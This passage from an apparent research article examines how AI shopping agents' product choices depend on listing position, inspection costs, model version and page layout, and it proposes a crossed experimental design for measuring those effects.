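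In the same study, models were less likely to detect products on the bottom shelf, but this effect was weaker when they received the shelf as text. This matches the ACES comparison, in which early positions gave products less of an advantage in the list.

A single weight for each position may still be too simple. *Fragile Preferences* (2025), which used résumés and colours, found that models favour the first option when all the options are good and later ones when quality is lower. Position can also change how much a sales message is worth. With GPT-4o, Buecheler and colleagues found that the sentence about experts' recommendations offset a price premium of 25.7% on the first card and 13.1% on the second. Reversing the order gives a fair average of the two, but a shop that always lists one seller first needs the separate figures, which an interaction term between position and the attribute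 would supply.

### Details that take effort to find

A page can also keep some details behind a click. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma's Tool-Lab, the test that Nordqvist describes, shows which details agents look up by having them request each piece of information separately. Eight models chose between coffee products. They had either a clear goal, the lowest price per unit of weight, or a vaguer one, and each request was either free or cost a simulated $10. The table shows how often they chose the product with the lowest unit price, averaged over the models.

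| | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | 89% | 29% |
| Specific goal | 94% | 83% |

With the vague goal and the cost, models often didn't ask for the package weight or the cents, which Tool-Lab stored separately from the dollars. Splitting a price is artificial, but models could still skip the weight when Wadi and Ma put the whole price in one field.

Because the agents often lacked the information to work out the unit price, their final purchases alone can't show how much weight they gave it. The researcher should therefore estimate both how often the agent looks up an attribute and how much weight the agent gives it once seen. The second estimate could be biased if the agent looks up details mainly when the choice is already close. Randomizing which details the agent sees at the start avoids this problem.

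Tool-Lab's $10 charge reduced correct choices by 60 percentage points with the vague goal and by 11 with the specific one, so the effect of the page depended heavily on the prompt. This contrast is more useful than the drop to 29%, which isn't a forecast for real shops because the charge is much more explicit than the effort of a click.

A listing's position can also affect whether the agent inspects it. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared five models with human field data over 7,000 sessions. The agents searched more widely than people did, and a low rank reduced their chance of inspecting a product by less than it did for people. The agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle.

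When the agents chose a product, position mattered mainly when reasoning effort (how much a model thinks before it answers) was set lower. Allouah and colleagues ran their models without built-in reasoning, so their results may overstate how much position on the same page would affect an agent that reasons at length.

### When the model changes

A new model version can change the agent's choices even when the shop and the prompt stay the same. When the official Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced its preview version during the ACES study, the weight on the top row rose from −0.071 to 0.586. A product in the top row went from 7% lower odds of being selected than an identical one below it to 80% higher odds.

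Market shares also changed with the new version. The Fitbit Versa lost 25.1 percentage points, and a Kenmore washing machine lost 25.6. For office lamps and toilet paper, the most frequently chosen product now came from a different brand. Allouah and colleagues varied only the products' positions, so this comparison can't show whether the new version also weighed price or ratings differently.

They did measure those weights twice under the same model names, in early August and late September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 gave very similar results both times. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weight on the top row rose from 0.344 to 0.659, which raises the top row's price headroom from 17% to 40%. The paper reports this as the only significant change. Converting the weights in its tables into ratios suggests another, because the headroom for Gemini's "Overall Pick" badge rose from 138% to 205%,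 more than three standard errors.

That second change weakens the earlier comparison of page and list. Against the September page, Gemini's badge headroom increases from 205% to 253%, which is within the noise. The increases for Claude and GPT-4.1 remain clear against either month. We can't tell from the published results why Gemini changed, but they show that the weights can change while the model name stays the same.

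There is less evidence on later model versions. Allouah and colleagues have retitled their paper to emphasise "Model Dependence" and now call agents' preferences unstable. Their poster adds Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and reports the same general pattern: models prefer cheaper, better-rated products, favour those the shop endorses, avoid sponsored ones and differ in how position affects their choices. The poster gives no weights, so readers can't calculate whether the price increase that offsets an extra tenth of a star has grown or shrunk.

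Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026) compares software recommendations from newer models. In September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol named WorkOS as its first choice for authentication in five of six answers, while GPT-6 Astra named Clerk in all six. Their first choices also differed for feature flags, database tools and several other categories. Six answers is a small sample, and the tracker doesn't vary price or quality, so it doesn't explain why the choices differ.

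A company can check for such changes by saving a set of choice tasks and rerunning it after every announced update and at regular intervals in between. Each run needs enough choice sets to detect a change. With about 3,750 per run, as ACES had for Claude, a rise in rating headroom from 35% to 45% would be about two and a half standard errors, but with 1,000 it would be little more than one. Reusing identical choice sets lets the company look directly at the tasks where the agent's choice changed.

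### Separating the model from the page

Determining whether a weight comes from the model or the page requires a crossed design, which runs every model with every prompt on every layout. ACES comes close, with three models, three prompts and two layouts. The table gives the headroom for the "Overall Pick" badge in all 18 combinations, again calculated from the published weights. The page figures come from September 2025, when the researchers ran all three prompts.

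| Headroom, page / list | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 79% / 168% | 64% / 178% | 205% / 253% |
| Ignore position | 48% / 78% | 39% / 64% | 107% / 100% |
| Ignore position, price-sensitive user | 0% / 7% | 1% / 1% | 4% / 13% |

Gemini has the highest headroom in all six combinations of prompt and layout, so its strong response to endorsements seems to come from the model rather than the prompt or layout. The effect of the layout depends on the prompt. On average across the models, moving from page to list raises the price that a seller could charge for a badged product by 43% with the default prompt, but by only 11% with the instruction to ignore position and 5% when the user is also price sensitive. A study with one prompt could therefore have found a large layout effect or almost none, depending on which prompt it used.

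These patterns can be written as a sum. Let $w_{mql}$ be an attribute's weight divided by the size of the price weight, for model $m$, prompt $q$ and layout $l$:

$$w_{mql} = \mu + a_m + b_q + c_l + (ab)_{mq} + (ac)_{ml} + (bc)_{ql} + (abc)_{mql}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average weight, $a_m$ is the part that depends only on the model, $b_q$ the part that depends only on the prompt, and $c_l$ the part that depends only on the layout. The remaining terms cover particular combinations. If $(ac)_{ml}$ is large, for example, model $m$ reacts unusually to layout $l$, and averages over other models or layouts won't predict its choices there. The pooled test with a free scale shows whether any two combinations differ in their weights, beyond any difference in how consistently the agent chooses.

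For GPT-4.1, the effect of a prompt depends on the layout. The instruction to ignore position lowers the price a seller could charge for a badged product by 15% on the page and by 41% in the list. When the user is price-sensitive, the model no longer favours the first product in the list but still favours the top row and first column of the page.

ACES can't say which feature of the list causes such differences, because its two layouts differ in too many ways. A better set of layouts changes one thing at a time:

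1. A screenshot of the shop's grid, with photos.
2. The same screenshot with a grey tile in place of every photo.
3. A screenshot of the same products in a single column, still with grey tiles.
4. The same column as plain text.
5. The same text as JSON records.

The instructions and the answer format stay the same throughout, and the badge always appears as the words "Overall Pick". The number of products should also stay at eight, since the length of the list can change the weights. A further JSON version could use true-or-false fields to test whether they make the badge stand out.

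Every combination of page layout and model version should use the same choice sets, so that differences in the weights don't come from the products. Eight arrangements are enough to put each of the eight products in each place once. If the agent answers with a letter or number, those labels need their own random order. The analysis must let the position terms differ between combinations.

The researcher should run the combinations in mixed order over the same few days. Otherwise, a change like Gemini's between August and September could look like an effect of the layout. Repeating one combination at the start and the end would reveal such a change. A model's reasoning effort counts as part of its version, so the researcher should treat two levels of effort as two models.

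Three models, three prompts and five layouts make 45 combinations. With 1,000 choice sets each, that is 45,000 choices, fewer than the 80,000 trials in ABxLab. Estimates for any one combination would have fairly wide margins of error, but each layout would appear in 9,000 choices, which is enough to measure the average effect of removing the photos or switching to JSON.

The layouts needn't come from a mock shop, because ABxLab can turn any existing website into a test, according to MIT Media Lab. The text versions could follow *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), which gives agents access to the same shops through ordinary web pages and three alternative interfaces. It measures whether the agents complete 91 shopping tasks, so a conjoint study would have to add the randomised products.

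The last check is to leave out one combination, such as the newest model on the JSON list, and predict its weights from the others using only $\mu$, $a_m$, $b_q$ and $c_l$. If the prediction is close, a company can test a new model on one layout and estimate its behaviour on the others. Otherwise, the company has to test the model on each page where it will shop.
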